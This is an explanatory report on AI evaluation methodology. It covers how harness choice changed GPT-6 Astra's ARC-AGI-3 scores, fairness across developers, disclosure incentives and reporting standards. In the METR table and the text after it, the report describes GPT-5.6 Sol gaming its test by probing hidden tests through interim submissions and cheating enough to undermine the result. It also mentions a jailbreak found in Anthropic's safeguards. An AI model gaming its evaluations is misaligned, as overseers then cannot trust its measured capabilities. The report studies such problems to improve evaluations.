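OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

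When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with its standard software and with software that used OpenAI's features. These are some of the scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

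Astra did much better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard software and maximum effort. The choice of software therefore affected the score more than the reasoning setting did.

The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with another company's model, because ARC Prize tests all models with the standard software. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what people could do with Astra, since any programmer can use the same features through OpenAI's API. An evaluator worried about misuse should give more weight to the 99.9% score, because attackers will not limit themselves to the standard software's minimal interface.

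Mixing the two kinds of score is misleading. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW made the same mistake and that the correct comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. Other companies' models can also score higher with better software. According to TNW, Nvidia built a set-up that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

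Letting each developer bring its own software gives companies with more engineers an advantage, but requiring standard software puts models trained to work in a different way at a disadvantage. Reporting scores from both set-ups, as ARC Prize now does, is better than choosing one. For a safety test, the evaluator could also give each developer the same number of days and the same computing budget to tune its set-up.

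The developers should not tune on the tasks that decide the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests keeping 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A benchmark with 200 tasks might then leave only 50 for the final test, where a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Fair tuning therefore requires a large benchmark, or the final scores will be too imprecise to compare.

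Testing two models the same way can also hide a difference between them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on a version of SecureBio's virology benchmark in which each question had one correct choice. Both models scored 59%. When SecureBio later required the models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the improvement. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI ran the test.

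Equal time can have a similar drawback. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found time limits for human red-teamers ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks. Such limits make a test more consistent and fair, but they also mean testers can cover fewer risks. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), some testers with little time kept returning to a risk area where harmful answers were easy to get. If testers do this with every model, the comparison is fair but does not cover the other risks. Evaluators could prevent this by dividing the hours between risk areas beforehand.

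New test material makes equal treatment easier, because no developer has had a chance to practise on it. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Does openness make a developer look worse?

Suppose two companies' models each have ten flaws of the kind in the earlier calculation. One company gives testers deep access, and they find eight on average. The other gives them only ordinary access, and they find about three. A reader who counts the reported flaws will think the second model is safer, although the models are equally flawed.

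The same thing can happen when researchers grade companies' reports. Reed and colleagues looked for missing details in the biological and chemical sections of OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed. Other companies had published no report on their flagship models or had disclosed too little for a useful comparison. As a result, the paper publicly listed the omissions of three of the most open companies but not those of less open ones.

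Readers can make a similar mistake about safeguards. The public knows that government testers found a severe jailbreak in Anthropic's system because Anthropic let them test it and disclosed what they found. A company that doesn't allow such tests has no findings from them to disclose, but its safeguards may be worse.

These cases show how readers might be misled, but not that any company has lost customers by being open or has refused access because it feared bad results. Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, a year after praising their collaboration, but fear of bad results is not the only possible reason. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the US had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models in June, and that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American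 technology companies.

One remedy is to give credit for disclosure itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they explained their methods and context. A report could get full marks for the item on review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying this. Reports from Mistral and on DeepSeek's R1 averaged 0.22, while Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 averaged 1.44. But the score measures only openness, so a company could score well with excellent documentation of a dangerous model.

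Evaluators can also limit comparisons between companies to tests they can run on everyone's models. Once the models are public, an evaluator can test them all through ordinary accounts, using the same methods and spending the same number of hours on each, and put the results in one table. Findings from deeper access would go in a separate section for each company, which would be left blank if the company refused that access. Readers, including customers and regulators, should treat a blank as an unknown risk, so that companies can't easily look safe by refusing access.

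### Ten facts a report should give

A reader can judge most tests by looking for ten facts. Here they are, with the answers from METR's published account of its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Fact | What to look for | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What each side knew about the model, the defences and the test | METR had a set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire and some of OpenAI's incident records |
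| Access | Which version the testers used, and what they could see or change | The final model, one with reduced protections, and the raw chain of thought, all through an API |
| Time | How many working days the testers had | Not given |
| Compute | How many tokens or attempts each task allowed | Not given |
| Skill | Who the testers were, and how many | An established evaluator, but no number of staff |
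| Order of moves | Whether the developer could change the model after seeing the test, or the testers could adapt to the model | METR tested the finished model on a suite it had already used for others |
| Feedback | What the attacker or the model learned during the test | In one task, the model used interim submissions to learn about hidden tests |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success, and who decided | Cheating counted as failure, but METR also gave the results under two other rules |
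| Right of reply | Whether the developer could correct errors | OpenAI reviewed the text, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Right to publish | What the developer could remove or block | OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information |

METR was very open about the scoring rule and about OpenAI's power over publication. A reader who disagrees with METR about how to score cheating can use one of the other two estimates. But without knowing the time and token budget, readers can't tell how hard METR tried to get the model's best performance, or whether another evaluator could have got much better results.

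These two missing facts can change what a result means. In the invented example of a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average, a team that searches for 40 hours has a 4% chance of finding it, while a team that searches for 4,000 hours has a 98% chance. Both teams might report that they found no serious flaws, but only the second team's report would be reassuring.

METR's test also shows that equal treatment does not guarantee a valid result. METR used the same suite and scoring rule as for earlier models, but this model cheated too much for the result to be robust.

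The developer's right of reply works best when it covers results that are too low as well as too high. A company has little reason to volunteer that its own staff got a higher score, so an evaluator can ask directly. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI formally told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company that knew of a much higher score would then have to disclose it or lie.

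Which of the ten facts matter most depends on the kind of test. For a safeguard evaluation, the order of moves and the attackers' budget matter a great deal. Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test should not artificially restrict attackers' computing power. For a comparison between companies, it matters more that each model had the same budget and scoring. Whether the developer can block a report matters for every kind of test, since it affects which results readers see.

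### What reporting standards already require

Several standards already ask for some of these facts. The most detailed is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with the help of 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, in six groups:

- the threat model, an example question, and the results that would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability;
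- the number and type of questions, and how people or models graded the answers;
- the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods;
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- a comparison with people, or a reason for not having one;
- the conclusions, what would have disproved them, and any notable disagreements about them.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the three companies' reports. At most 23 of its criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives to each other. At least one report partly met 16 of them, but no report met the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or specific conditions that would have disproved its conclusions.

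The missing facts can affect how a reader understands the risk. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had. Still, readers of Google's report would have learned that Gemini had improved, but not that it was already doing about as well as experts.

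Reed and colleagues followed a fair procedure themselves. Two people graded most tests independently, and all three authors then discussed the disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before deciding on the final grades. The companies could therefore point out errors, but they did not get to approve the result.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could meet every criterion by fully describing a bad test. The first version also excludes red-teaming and uplift studies, and it has no criterion for which side moves last or whether an evaluator is free to publish.

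Other standards fill some of these gaps. AISI has a template of questions for evaluating safeguards, some of them based on its five-step process. Staufer and colleagues' audit cards cover details such as who the evaluators were, how the company chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for making such tests more valid, open and repeatable. NAAIMES built on that draft and recommends that evaluators record each change to the set-up, why they made it and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

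Reports most often omit the facts that readers need to judge fairness. The 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 that Staufer and colleagues sampled scored an average of 1.25 out of 2 for explaining what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the company selected and paid the evaluators. Reporting may have improved since then, but METR's 2026 account still omitted the time and token budget. Adding them would take one sentence and reveal nothing dangerous.

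Some details would be dangerous to publish. In an article that AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold material such as weapons-related questions and working jailbreaks. STREAM lets a developer show these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone.
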